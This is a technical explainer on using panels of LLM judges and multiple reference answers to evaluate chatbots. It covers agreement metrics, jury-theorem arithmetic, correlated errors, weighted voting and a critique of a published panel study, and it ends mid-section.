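# Combining several judge models or several reference answers when evaluating language models

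## Judges, reference answers and the ways to combine them

A judge is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other models. Evaluators use judges because most of what a chatbot writes has no single correct wording. A simple program can check a multiple-choice answer but not an explanation or a summary, and having people check these is slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the practice, which it called "LLM-as-a-judge". In that study, excluding ties, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%.

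Judges make mistakes, and combining several judges or reference answers is one way to reduce them. An evaluator can have a panel of several judges grade the same item separately, then merge their verdicts by a vote or an average. Or the evaluator can give one judge several good reference answers to compare the output with.

### Three ways to ask a judge

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Why does the Earth have seasons?" and it answers, "The Earth's axis tilts, so each hemisphere gets more direct sunlight for part of the year."

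In the simplest setting, the judge scores a single output. Its prompt contains the question, the answer and an instruction to give a score from 1 to 5, and the judge returns, say, a 4. It can rely only on its instructions and what it learned in training.

An evaluator can also give the judge a reference answer, which is an answer taken as good, such as "Seasons come from the tilt of the Earth's axis." The judge then only has to decide whether the output agrees with the reference. Here it does, so the judge returns "correct".

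In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two outputs and picks the better one. For example, the prompt might show the tilt answer next to "In summer the Earth is nearer to the Sun", and the judge should choose the tilt answer. Han and Kim (2026) used a typical prompt in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. The judge must decide which response better serves the user's request, may give up to three sentences of justification, and must end with a line containing A, B or tie.

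Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), who proposed grading by panel in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, write the three settings as *J(a)*, *J(a, r)* and *J(a, b)*, where *J* is the judge, *a* and *b* are outputs and *r* is the reference. The settings can be combined. For example, a pairwise prompt can also contain a reference. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also includes listwise judging, where the judge ranks a set of outputs at once. Pairwise judging picks up small differences that separate scores can miss, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so nine chatbots make 36 pairs.

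### Two meanings of "gold"

Researchers use the word "gold" for two things. A gold reference is an answer that a person wrote or verified, and the judge sees it. A gold label is a verdict on a particular output, usually from one or more people. The judge never sees this verdict, which evaluators use afterwards to check whether the judge was right. "Human label" is the clearer name for it. Chen and colleagues add to the confusion by calling the expert's verdict a "reference judgment" while giving some judges "reference information" in the same benchmark.

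The reference or the human label can be wrong while the other is right. Suppose a carelessly written reference reads "The Earth is closer to the Sun in summer." The chatbot's tilt answer contradicts it, so the judge returns "incorrect". An astronomer labels the answer correct, and the tally records a judge error even though the reference was wrong. Now suppose the reference is right and the chatbot gives the distance explanation. The judge returns "incorrect", but the annotator shares the popular misconception and labels the answer correct, so the wrong label is also counted as a judge error.

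Both faults occur in practice. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the mathematics and reasoning questions of MT-Bench, a popular test of chatbots, and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. They also collected three expert labels on each of 1,200 model responses. The experts were unanimous on only 54%, and the team discarded 14% as too ambiguous. When annotators disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its verdict, and the annotators were willing to change their choice in 34% of these cases.

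The question the annotators answered also matters. Verga and colleagues asked theirs whether the output contains the reference answer. This isolates the judge's ability to match texts, but a wrong reference makes both the label and the judge's verdict wrong, so the judge still looks accurate.

An evaluator also cannot assume that a judge follows the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and counted a verdict as right only if it followed the reference in the prompt. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% because it often graded from its own knowledge. The newer GPT-5's accuracy fell only slightly, from 97.6% to 95.3%. Whether GPT-4o's behaviour is a defect depends on the evaluator's purpose. It does harm when the reference is more recent than the judge's training data, but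 may help when the reference is plainly wrong.

### Accuracy, kappa and rank correlation

Judge accuracy is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the human label. It is easy to understand but can be inflated. If humans label 80 of 100 outputs correct, a judge that returns "correct" every time has an accuracy of 80%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

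Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ is the share that chance would produce if judge and human kept their overall proportions of verdicts but assigned them at random. Take a judge with these results on 100 outputs:

| | Judge: correct | Judge: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label: correct | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Human label: incorrect | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

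The two agree on 70 + 10 = 80 outputs, so $p_o$ = 0.80. By chance, both would choose "correct" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and "incorrect" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so $p_e$ = 0.68. Kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. The judge that always returns "correct" has the same accuracy but a kappa of zero.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. Verga and colleagues treat values above 0.8 as strong and above 0.6 as moderate, while noting that opinions vary. Human annotators do not agree perfectly with each other either, and *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports an average kappa of 0.801 between them on 1,994 items. Agreement between judges and experts can also depend heavily on the reference. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, Krumdick and colleagues found a kappa of 0.69 when the judges had a human-written reference, 0.46 when they had none, and 0.21 when the reference was deliberately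 wrong.

Developers often want to know which of several systems is best, not how each did on a single item. The evaluator then averages the verdicts for each system, or computes its win rate, and ranks the systems by the result. Rank correlation measures how well this ranking agrees with the one from human votes. Kendall's tau, the usual version, is the number of system pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite order, all divided by the total number of pairs. With nine systems and two of the 36 pairs reversed, tau is (34 − 2) / 36, or 0.89.

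A judge can do well on one measure and badly on the other, because a ranking depends on where the errors fall as well as how many there are. Say system A answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and system B answers 60. A judge that gets a random fifth of all verdicts wrong will credit A with about 62 correct answers and B with about 56, so the gap shrinks but A stays first. Another judge's only errors are accepting 16 of B's 40 wrong answers. Its accuracy over the 200 answers is 92%, compared with the first judge's 80%, but it ranks B first, with 76 correct answers to A's 70.

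*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument and tests 48 judge set-ups on outputs from 63 systems. The better judges of single items were not always better at ranking the systems. *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that plain text matching ranked models about as well as GPT-4 Turbo did, despite much lower agreement on individual answers.

Judge models do not always rank systems reliably. Han and Kim had five current judges compare 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which users had already voted. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had a kappa of only 0.27 but still ranked the nine systems with a tau of 0.89. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and a tau of 0.17, which is close to a random order. Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may explain its low scores. The median tau was 0.67, below the threshold of 0.8 that they had set in advance for a stable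 ranking. The kappas may be low partly because each pair had only one user's vote.

### Where a single judge goes wrong

The order of the answers can change a pairwise verdict. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues gave judges two very similar answers and then swapped them. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24%. Their remedy, which is still standard, is to run both orders, count a win only if the same answer wins twice, and otherwise record a tie. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges* (a different paper with the same main title), found almost no preference for the first position in five later models, but that test used pairs of identical answers, where a tie is the obvious verdict. On real pairs, Han and Kim found that between 78.5% and 89.4% of verdicts stayed the same after the swap, depending on the judge. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CodeJudgeBench*,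 report that judges of computer code remain sensitive to order.

Many judges, but not all, prefer longer answers. Soumik padded answers to nearly three times their length and measured the share of verdicts for the long version minus the share for the short one. Llama 3.3-70B favored the long version by 0.44, while Claude Sonnet 4 favored the short one by 0.12. When two answers had the same content but only one used markdown formatting, four of the five judges favored the formatted one by 0.40 or more.

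Judges may also favour their own outputs or those of other models from the same company. Han and Kim found that, compared with human votes, Claude Opus 5.5 overrated Anthropic's systems by 0.17 more than it did other companies', on a scale from 0 to 1. For Haiku 4.5, also from Anthropic, the difference was 0.14 in favour of other companies' systems. Some of what earlier studies called self-preference is probably just confusion. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions that the judge had failed and replaced its wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. The judge often voted for that answer too. With this control, only 51% of the earlier examples stayed statistically significant.

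Missing knowledge is the hardest of a judge's weaknesses to fix without outside information. When GPT-4o used its own answers as references in pairwise grading, Krumdick and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on those it had not. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading marks the mistake as correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges therefore inflate the scores of models weaker than themselves.

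### The possible combinations

Suppose we have three judge models and three good references for the seasons answer. One reference mentions only the tilt, another adds the longer summer days, and the last adds the higher angle of the Sun.

| Arrangement | Example | Judge calls per output |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one reference | The starting point | 1 |
| Several judges, one reference | Three models vote | 3 |
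| One judge, several references in turn | One model, three separate prompts | 3 |
| One judge, several references together | One model, one longer prompt | 1 |
| One judge asked repeatedly | One model, one reference, five runs | 5 |
| Several judges, several references | Three models, three prompts each | 9 |
| The same with repetition | Three models, three prompts each, five runs | 45 |

When every reference has its own prompt, the number of calls is judges × references × runs, and comparing each pair in both orders doubles it. Krumdick and colleagues, for example, took a majority over five runs and also reversed each pair, so each judge needed ten calls per pair.

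Extra judges and extra references address different errors. Extra judges help with mistakes that the other judges do not make, but they do little about a bias that most of the panel shares. If four of five judges favor markdown, a majority vote will usually favor it too. Extra references help when a good output differs from the one answer the evaluator wrote. For example, an output that explains the seasons by the Sun's height in the sky might fail against a reference that mentions only the tilt of the Earth's axis, but pass against a fuller one that mentions both. The evaluator then has to decide whether to keep the best match (the maximum rule), average all the matches (the mean rule) or take a vote.

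Repeating a judgment addresses only the judge's random variation, which can be considerable. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges score the same answers ten times and found the ratings inconsistent from run to run. But the amount of variation differs greatly between models. When Han and Kim had models judge about 500 pairs three times, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same verdict all three times on every pair, so repeating the judgment added no information. GPT-6 Luna gave the same verdict all three times on 81% of pairs.

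A cascade reduces the number of judge calls by running a cheap judge first and using further judges only for outputs on which its verdict is doubtful or disputed. If the first judge settles eight outputs in ten and two more judges evaluate the rest, the average is 1.4 calls per output, compared with three for the full panel.

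## Why a vote can be more accurate than its members, and when it cannot

A majority vote corrects a judge's mistake whenever most of the panel gets that item right. If the judges err on different items, the vote can be more accurate than any single judge. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the probabilities for human voters in 1785, and the same arithmetic applies to a panel of language models.

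### Independent judges of equal accuracy

Suppose three judges each decide whether an output is correct, each is right on 80% of items, and their errors are independent, so one judge's mistake on an item doesn't make the others more likely to be wrong. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, where the factor of 3 is there because any one of the three could be the judge who is wrong. The majority is right in both cases, so its accuracy is 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, or 89.6%.

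For any odd number of judges *k*, each with accuracy *p*, the majority's accuracy is

$$P_k = \sum_{h=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{h}\, p^h (1-p)^{k-h}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly *h* judges are right, and the sum runs over every *h* that makes a majority.

| Judges | Each 40% accurate | Each 60% accurate | Each 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 35.2% | 64.8% | 89.6% |
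| 5 | 31.7% | 68.3% | 94.2% |
| 9 | 26.7% | 73.3% | 98.0% |

Condorcet's jury theorem applies when there are two possible verdicts, one of them right, and the judges are independent and equally accurate. If each judge is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy rises with every pair of added judges and approaches 100%. If each is right less than half the time, the majority's accuracy falls towards zero as judges are added. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) point out in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* that the majority of just thirteen voters, each 80% accurate, is right more than 99% of the time.

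Adding two judges to a panel of three changes the verdict only if the first three split 2–1 and both new judges vote with the minority. If each judge is right 80% of the time, the right answer has one of the three votes on 9.6% of items. Both new judges are right on 64% of those, which corrects the verdict on 6.1% of all items. The right answer has two of the three votes on 38.4% of items, and both new judges are wrong on 4% of those, which turns a correct verdict into a wrong one on 1.5% of all items. The panel's accuracy therefore rises by 4.6 percentage points, from 89.6% to 94.2%. Adding one judge to a single judge doesn't improve accuracy, because the pair is still right 80% of the time if a coin toss settles disagreements.

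The size of the majority also matters. When three independent 80% judges split 2–1, the majority is right only 80% of the time, because two opposing votes cancel and leave one judge's opinion. When all three agree, they are right 98.5% of the time. In general, if both verdicts were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the majority is right are the odds for one judge, *p*/(1 − *p*), raised to the power of the winning margin. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the example of 14 advisers who are each 70% accurate. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 vote.

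Disagreement therefore doesn't prove that a panel works badly. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that when 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet each side gets at least two votes in about 61% of cases.

### When weaker judges help a stronger one

Real judges differ in accuracy, and a majority vote can be less accurate than the best judge alone. Take a panel with one judge at 90% and two at 70%, again with independent errors. Both weaker judges are right on 49% of items, and the majority is then right whatever the strong judge decides. Exactly one of them is right on 42% of items, and the strong judge's vote then decides the majority, which is right 90% of the time. The majority's overall accuracy is 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.9 = 86.8%, compared with 90% for the strong judge alone.

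The vote differs from the strong judge's verdict only when both weaker judges oppose it. Call the strong judge's accuracy *s* and the weaker judges' accuracy *w*. The panel gains an item when the strong judge is wrong and both others are right, with probability (1 − *s*)*w*². It loses one when the strong judge is right and both others are wrong, with probability *s*(1 − *w*)². The panel beats the strong judge if the gain exceeds the loss, which rearranges to

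$$\left(\frac{w}{1-w}\right)^2 > \frac{s}{1-s}$$

So the square of each weaker judge's odds of being right must exceed the strong judge's odds. A 90% judge has odds of 9 to 1, so each weaker judge needs odds above 3 to 1, which means more than 75% accuracy. At 70% accuracy, the odds are 2.33 to 1, and their square is 5.4, which is less than 9.

| Accuracy of the strong judge | Accuracy that each of two weaker judges must exceed |
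|---|---|
| 70% | 60.4% |
| 80% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 75.0% |
| 95% | 81.3% |
| 99% | 90.9% |

If the two weaker judges have different accuracies, the product of their odds replaces the square. Judges at 80% and 70% have odds of 4 and 2.33, whose product is 9.33. This is slightly above the odds of 9 for a 90% judge, so adding them to that judge raises the accuracy to 90.2%.

Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, in *Are Two Better than One?*, extend this to larger panels. Adding two judges to an odd-sized panel always makes the majority vote more accurate if the product of the new judges' odds of being right exceeds the odds of the best existing member. Both new judges can be less accurate than every existing member. For example, three judges who are each right 70% of the time reach 78.4% by majority vote, and adding one at 60% and one at 65% raises this to 79.6%.

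In a larger panel this condition is sufficient but not necessary. Adding two judges with 70% accuracy to one with 90% makes the vote less accurate than the best judge alone, and adding four still leaves it slightly behind, at 89.0%. Adding six raises it to 91.1%, but this gain of about one point takes seven calls per item and depends on all seven judges being independent.

A panel can beat its average member much more easily than its best one. Feld and Grofman (1984), in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*, prove that if every member is right at least half the time, a majority vote of independent members is at least as accurate as the members' average. The panel at 90%, 70% and 70% reaches 86.8%, ten points above its members' average of 76.7%. An evaluator who already knows which judge is best would lose three points by using the panel instead.

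### Weighting votes by log-odds

A simple majority gives the 70% judges too much influence. If an evaluator knows each judge's accuracy, there is a better rule. When a judge with accuracy *p* returns "correct", that verdict is *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely if the output really is correct as if it is not. For independent judges these ratios multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. So the most accurate rule gives judge *j* the weight

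$$w_j = \ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$$

then adds up the weights on each side and picks the heavier side. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, present this result for independent voters and two verdicts that are equally likely beforehand. A judge's weight depends only on its own accuracy, so it stays the same in any panel.

A 90% judge has a weight of 2.20 and a 70% judge 0.85. Two 70% judges together have 1.69, so they can never outvote the 90% judge. The optimal rule for this panel is to follow the strong judge, and the other two calls do not improve accuracy. If the weaker judges were 80% accurate, their weights would be 1.39 each and 2.77 together. They could then overrule the strong judge, and the weighted rule would be the same as a simple majority, with an accuracy of 92.8%.

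In a larger panel, a weighted vote can be more accurate than both the best voter alone and a simple majority. Shapley and Grofman give an example of five voters with accuracies of 90%, 90%, 60%, 60% and 60%. One of the best voters alone is right 90% of the time, a simple majority 87.7%, and a weighted vote 92.7%. The weighted vote follows the two strong voters when they agree and the majority of the other three when they disagree.

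If one verdict is more common than the other, the evaluator should add its log-odds to the weighted vote. Suppose that 80% of a chatbot's outputs are correct. The evaluator starts with a weight of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in favour of "correct". If three judges, each 70% accurate, vote 2–1 for "incorrect", the net weight of their votes is only 0.85, so the output still has a 63% probability of being correct.

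But the evaluator needs labelled items to know each member's accuracy. Grofman and colleagues propose weighting each member without labels, by the fraction of items on which it agrees with the majority, minus one half. This works only if errors are independent. If several judges share a mistake, they form the majority on those items, and the method lowers the weight of a judge that gets them right.

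### When judges share errors

The judges' independence matters more than their individual accuracy. Suppose three judges grade 100 items and each is wrong on 20, for 60 wrong verdicts. The majority is wrong on an item when at least two judges are, so its accuracy depends on how those 60 errors are spread across the items.

| How the errors fall | Items the majority gets wrong | Majority accuracy |
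|---|---|---|
| No two judges ever err on the same item | 0 | 100% |
| Independently | 10.4 on average | 89.6% |
| All three err on the same 20 items | 20 | 80% |
| Exactly two judges err on each of 30 items | 30 | 70% |

The same three judges can therefore make a perfect panel or one that is worse than any of its members.

A vote often improves accuracy less than it would if its members' errors were independent. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combines three classifiers that identify members of the public speaking at city council meetings. Their accuracies were 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7%, and a majority vote reached 87.7%. With independent errors, the vote would have reached 94.3%. The paper describes the result as consistent with weak positive correlation, but a shortfall of more than six points suggests that the errors overlap a good deal. The gain can be even smaller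 for judge models. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found that three-judge panels added just 0.06 points when single judges were near 89%.

One likely reason is that some items mislead every judge. A wrong answer might repeat a popular misconception, or spotting the mistake might require facts that none of the models learned. Suppose all judges fail on the same 10% of items, and on the other 90% they are independent and right 8 times in 9. Each judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 8/9 = 80%, the same as before. But the accuracy of a three-judge majority vote is now 0.9 × 0.966 = 86.9%, and adding more judges cannot raise it above 90%.

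| Judges | Independent errors | All judges fail on the same 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 90.0% |

Shared difficulty does not always set a limit like this. Suppose half the items are easy, with each judge right 95% of the time, and half are hard, with each right 65% of the time. The average accuracy is again 80%, and the errors are again correlated, because judges tend to fail on the hard half. A majority vote of three judges is right only 85.6% of the time, but a vote of nine is right 91.4% of the time. Accuracy approaches 100% as more judges are added, because each judge is right more often than not even on hard items.

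*Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as more judges of this kind vote, the majority's error rate approaches the share of items on which a typical judge is right less than half the time. Additional votes remove errors on items that judges usually get right, but make the wrong verdict more certain on items they usually get wrong.

The philosophers Dietrich and Spiekermann make a similar criticism of the jury theorem itself. In *Jury Theorems*, they argue that its two main premises, independence and competence, are in tension. Judges may well be independent on a given item, since whatever makes that item hard is the same for all of them. But nobody can assume that they are more than 50% accurate on every item. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that larger groups are more reliable, but that the theorem's "infallible" huge group depends on unjustified premises.

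Shared errors also make agreement less reliable. Three independent judges that are each 80% accurate are unanimous on 52% of items and wrong on 1.5% of those. In the example with the shared 10%, the judges are unanimous on 73% of items and wrong on 13.8% of those. An evaluator who sees only the votes would probably trust this second panel more, because its members disagree less often.

A vote can also lose its advantage when judges copy one another. Grofman and colleagues describe a large group in which each member is 60% accurate but has a 20% chance of following an "opinion leader", who is also 60% accurate. When the leader is wrong, only 60% of the remaining four-fifths vote correctly, which is 48% of the group, so the majority is wrong too. When the leader is right, the majority is right. The group is therefore exactly as accurate as its leader, however large it grows. With members who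 are 80% accurate, it takes a 37.5% chance of following the leader to produce the same effect. This is a reason to have judges grade without seeing each other's verdicts.

### Effective votes

The correlation between two judges' errors measures how much more often they fail together than independent judges would. It is 0 for independent judges and 1 for judges that always fail on the same items. In the example with the shared 10%, two judges are both wrong on 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² = 11.1% of items. Independent judges would both be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Dividing the difference by the variance of a single judge's errors, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, gives a correlation of about 0.44.

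With this number, an evaluator can estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth. On any item, some share of the panel votes correctly. For *k* independent judges, the variance of that share is *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*, so it settles down as the panel grows. If every pair of judges has an error correlation of *r*, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, as *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows. The panel's vote share therefore varies as much as that of a smaller, independent panel of size

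$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

This is the number of effective votes. With *r* = 0.44, three judges have 1.6 effective votes, five have 1.8 and nine have 2.0. However many judges are added, the number cannot exceed 1/*r*, or about 2.3. *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (2013) describes the same limit for older machine-learning classifiers, concluding that a large collection with a correlation of 0.1 behaves like about ten independent classifiers. For language-model judges, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used the mean correlation over all pairs as *r* and found that nine judges had about two effective votes.

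Effective votes do not by themselves determine how accurate the majority is. The correlation shows how often two judges fail together, but a majority of three also depends on how often all three do. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, gives a formula for three judges that makes this concrete. It assumes that judges' accuracy varies smoothly from item to item, following a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). The majority's accuracy is then

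$$M = \frac{p\,\bigl(p+r(1-p)\bigr)\bigl(3-2p+r(2p-1)\bigr)}{1+r}$$

With *p* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.44, this gives 82.1%. The example with the shared 10% has the same accuracy and correlation, but gives 86.9%.

Counting failures over 1,000 items shows where the difference comes from. In both cases, each of the three pairs of judges fails together on 111 items, which gives 333 joint failures in total. An item on which all three judges fail counts as three joint failures, one for each pair, while an item on which exactly two fail counts as one. But the panel gives only one wrong verdict on either kind of item.

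| | Shared 10% | Zhang's formula |
|---|---|---|
| All three judges wrong | 101 items | 77 items |
| Exactly two judges wrong | 30 items | 103 items |
| Majority wrong | 131 items | 180 items |

So for a given correlation, three judges do better if their failures are concentrated on a few items that all of them get wrong. The accuracy ceiling for large panels is 90% when the judges all fail on the same 10% of items, but 84.1% under the beta distribution, because that is the share of items on which a typical judge is right more than half the time.

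A panel whose judges' errors are less correlated can still have a less accurate majority. If exactly two of three judges err on each of 30 items out of 100, and each pair errs together on 10 of them, the correlation is 0.375. This is lower than 0.44, so the formula gives the panel more effective votes, 1.7 compared with 1.6, but its majority is only 70% accurate.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* converts effective votes into accuracy by using a bell curve to approximate the number of correct votes. For three judges with *p* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.44, the approximation gives 82.8%, which is close to Zhang's figure but four points below the example with the shared 10%. The approximation is a useful rough guide, but an evaluator with labelled items can count how often the majority is right.

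Dependence also undermines the log-odds weights, which are optimal only for independent judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan) constructs a case where two judges tend to agree when the right verdict is 0 and disagree when it is 1, so two votes for 1 are evidence for 0. Other voting rules are designed to use such patterns, which must first be learned from data.

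### Averaging numerical scores

When judges give scores, the usual way to combine them is to take the average. Suppose each judge's score is the true quality of the output, plus a common bias *b*, plus an error that changes from item to item. The bias is the amount by which the whole panel scores too high or too low on average. The changing errors average zero, have variance *v*, and have correlation *r* between any two judges. The expected squared error of an average over *k* judges is

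$$b^2 + v\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right)$$

The second term is the variance of the average. It is the sum of *k* variances of *v* and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of *rv*, divided by *k*². It also equals *v* divided by the number of effective votes, so for averaged scores that number does fully determine the variance. As the panel grows, (1 − *r*)/*k* approaches zero, but *rv* and the bias term do not change.

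Suppose judges score on a scale from 1 to 10, and their scores are half a point too high on average. Their errors vary around that average with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.25 between judges.

| Judges | Variance | Squared bias | Total | Typical error (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.12 points |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.87 points |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.76 points |
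| Unlimited | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.71 points |

Going from one judge to three reduces the typical error by a quarter of a point. Adding six more reduces it by another tenth of a point, and any number of judges beyond that can reduce it by only about a twentieth of a point more.

An advantage of mixing judges is that their different biases can cancel. If one judge scores half a point too high and another half a point too low, the average of the two has no bias. Averaging leaves only the bias that the judges share, such as a preference for markdown.

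When an evaluator compares chatbots over several hundred items, errors that vary independently from one item to the next largely cancel, even if all the judges make the same ones. A common bias does not cancel. The ranking stays the same if the bias raises every chatbot's score equally, but it can change if the bias favours one chatbot's style. The evaluator can estimate the bias by having people score a sample of each chatbot's outputs, and then subtract it.

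## Panels against single judges in published tests

In theory, a panel can be more accurate than its best member or less accurate than all of them. Most real panels fall in between, so whether a panel looks successful depends on which single judge researchers compare it with.

### The study behind the case for panels

Verga and colleagues at the AI company Cohere first made the case for panels. In early 2024, GPT-4 was the usual judge, although it was expensive and tended to favour its own outputs. The team proposed instead a panel of three smaller models from different companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

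The tests used six datasets. In five of them, chatbots answered factual questions using search results. For Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the chatbot received one set of results. For Bamboogle and a second version of HotpotQA, it could search repeatedly. Each judge saw the question, a short reference answer and the chatbot's output, and returned "True" or "False", with the majority deciding the verdict. The paper calls this "max voting", which is unrelated to the maximum rule for several references. Professional annotators labelled between 316 and 784 outputs per dataset, with three people on each output in two of the datasets and one person in the others.

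The sixth dataset contained 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. Each judge compared chatbots' answers with those of an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale. Three judges choosing among five scores often have no majority, so the team averaged their scores. The team then ranked nine chatbots by these averages and measured how closely this ranking matched the one based on the website's human votes.

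The table gives kappas against human labels for the first five datasets and the correlation between the two rankings for the last. The "average member" is the plain mean of the three members' figures.

| Dataset | Panel | GPT-4 | Average member | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.763 | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.749 (Haiku) |
| TriviaQA | 0.906 | 0.841 | 0.885 | 0.902 (Command R) |
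| HotpotQA | 0.867 | 0.830 | 0.840 | 0.873 (Haiku) |
| Bamboogle, repeated search | 0.896 | not tested | 0.876 | 0.898 (Haiku) |
| HotpotQA, repeated search | 0.871 | not tested | 0.854 | 0.886 (Command R) |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.917 | 0.817 | 0.861 | 0.883 (Haiku, GPT-3.5) |

The panel's kappa was 0.037 to 0.136 higher than GPT-4's on all four datasets where both acted as judges. The paper's abstract reports that the panel did better on all six datasets, but the kappa tables for the two repeated-search datasets do not include GPT-4 as a judge.

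### GPT-4 was a weak opponent

On Natural Questions, GPT-4 had a kappa of 0.627, lower than the 0.651 of a program that checks whether the reference answer appears in the output. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was drawing on its own knowledge when it only needed to match two texts. They rewrote the prompt to tell it not to "overthink" the task or worry about outside facts. Its kappa rose to 0.725, which closed almost three-quarters of the gap to the panel.

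The team also gave the new prompt to the other judges. Haiku improved slightly, to 0.757, but Command R fell to 0.687 and GPT-3.5 to 0.509, which lowered the panel's score to 0.699. GPT-4 therefore beat the panel only with the new prompt. With the better prompt for each, the panel scores 0.763, Haiku alone 0.757 and GPT-4 0.725.

The original prompt was not neutral either, because for the three single-search datasets the team had tried prompts with 8, 10 and 16 examples and kept the one with the best average agreement across all the judges. That is a reasonable way to choose a common prompt, but it doesn't show how well each judge would do with a prompt chosen for it.

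### The same results against the best member

The results support the claim that a panel is better than one large judge when that judge is GPT-4 with the original prompts. They also support the claim that a panel is better than its average member on all six datasets, with leads of 0.017 to 0.056. Neither claim implies that a panel is better than its best member.

The panel scored higher than its best member in three of six comparisons and lower in the other three. Its leads in question answering were tiny. A kappa difference of 0.014 on the 688 Natural Questions outputs corresponds to a net gain of at most about five verdicts, and 0.004 on the 316 TriviaQA outputs to about one. On the other three question sets, Haiku or Command R alone did slightly better than the panel with a third of the calls.

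The panel's lead on Chatbot Arena looks larger, but it is fragile because it rests on only 36 pairs of chatbots. The panel's Kendall's tau was 0.778, compared with 0.730 for GPT-3.5, 0.722 for Haiku and 0.667 for GPT-4. The panel put four pairs in the wrong order, Haiku five and GPT-4 six.

The panel did have one advantage over every member that the kappas do not show: its errors varied less from chatbot to chatbot, which matters for ranking them. Verga and colleagues measured how far each judge's estimate of a chatbot's accuracy was from the human estimate. The standard deviation of these errors across chatbots was lowest for the panel, at 2.2 points, and highest for GPT-3.5, at 6.1 points. On Bamboogle, each judge scored its own outputs most generously, but a judge has only one vote in a panel of three.

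Later papers that cite this study tend to omit its single-judge baseline. Laddha and colleagues accurately write that diverse small panels can outperform a single large judge. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, write that panels "can improve human agreement and reduce cost". That is true when a panel replaces GPT-4, but a reader who already uses Haiku would make three times as many calls for roughly the same agreement. Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, list the study among those that evaluate outputs "in exact match settings". Its references were short, but the judges accepted different wordings, and the study used exact matching only as a baseline.

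### Gains in question answering, search and exam grading

Badshah and Sajjad found some of the better evidence for panels. They used Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1 70B both to write answers and to judge them. They took 100 questions each from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions. Three graduate students labelled every answer, and their majority vote served as the human label. Each judge received a question, a reference and an answer, and returned "True" or "False".

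This gives nine comparisons, one for each dataset and answering model.

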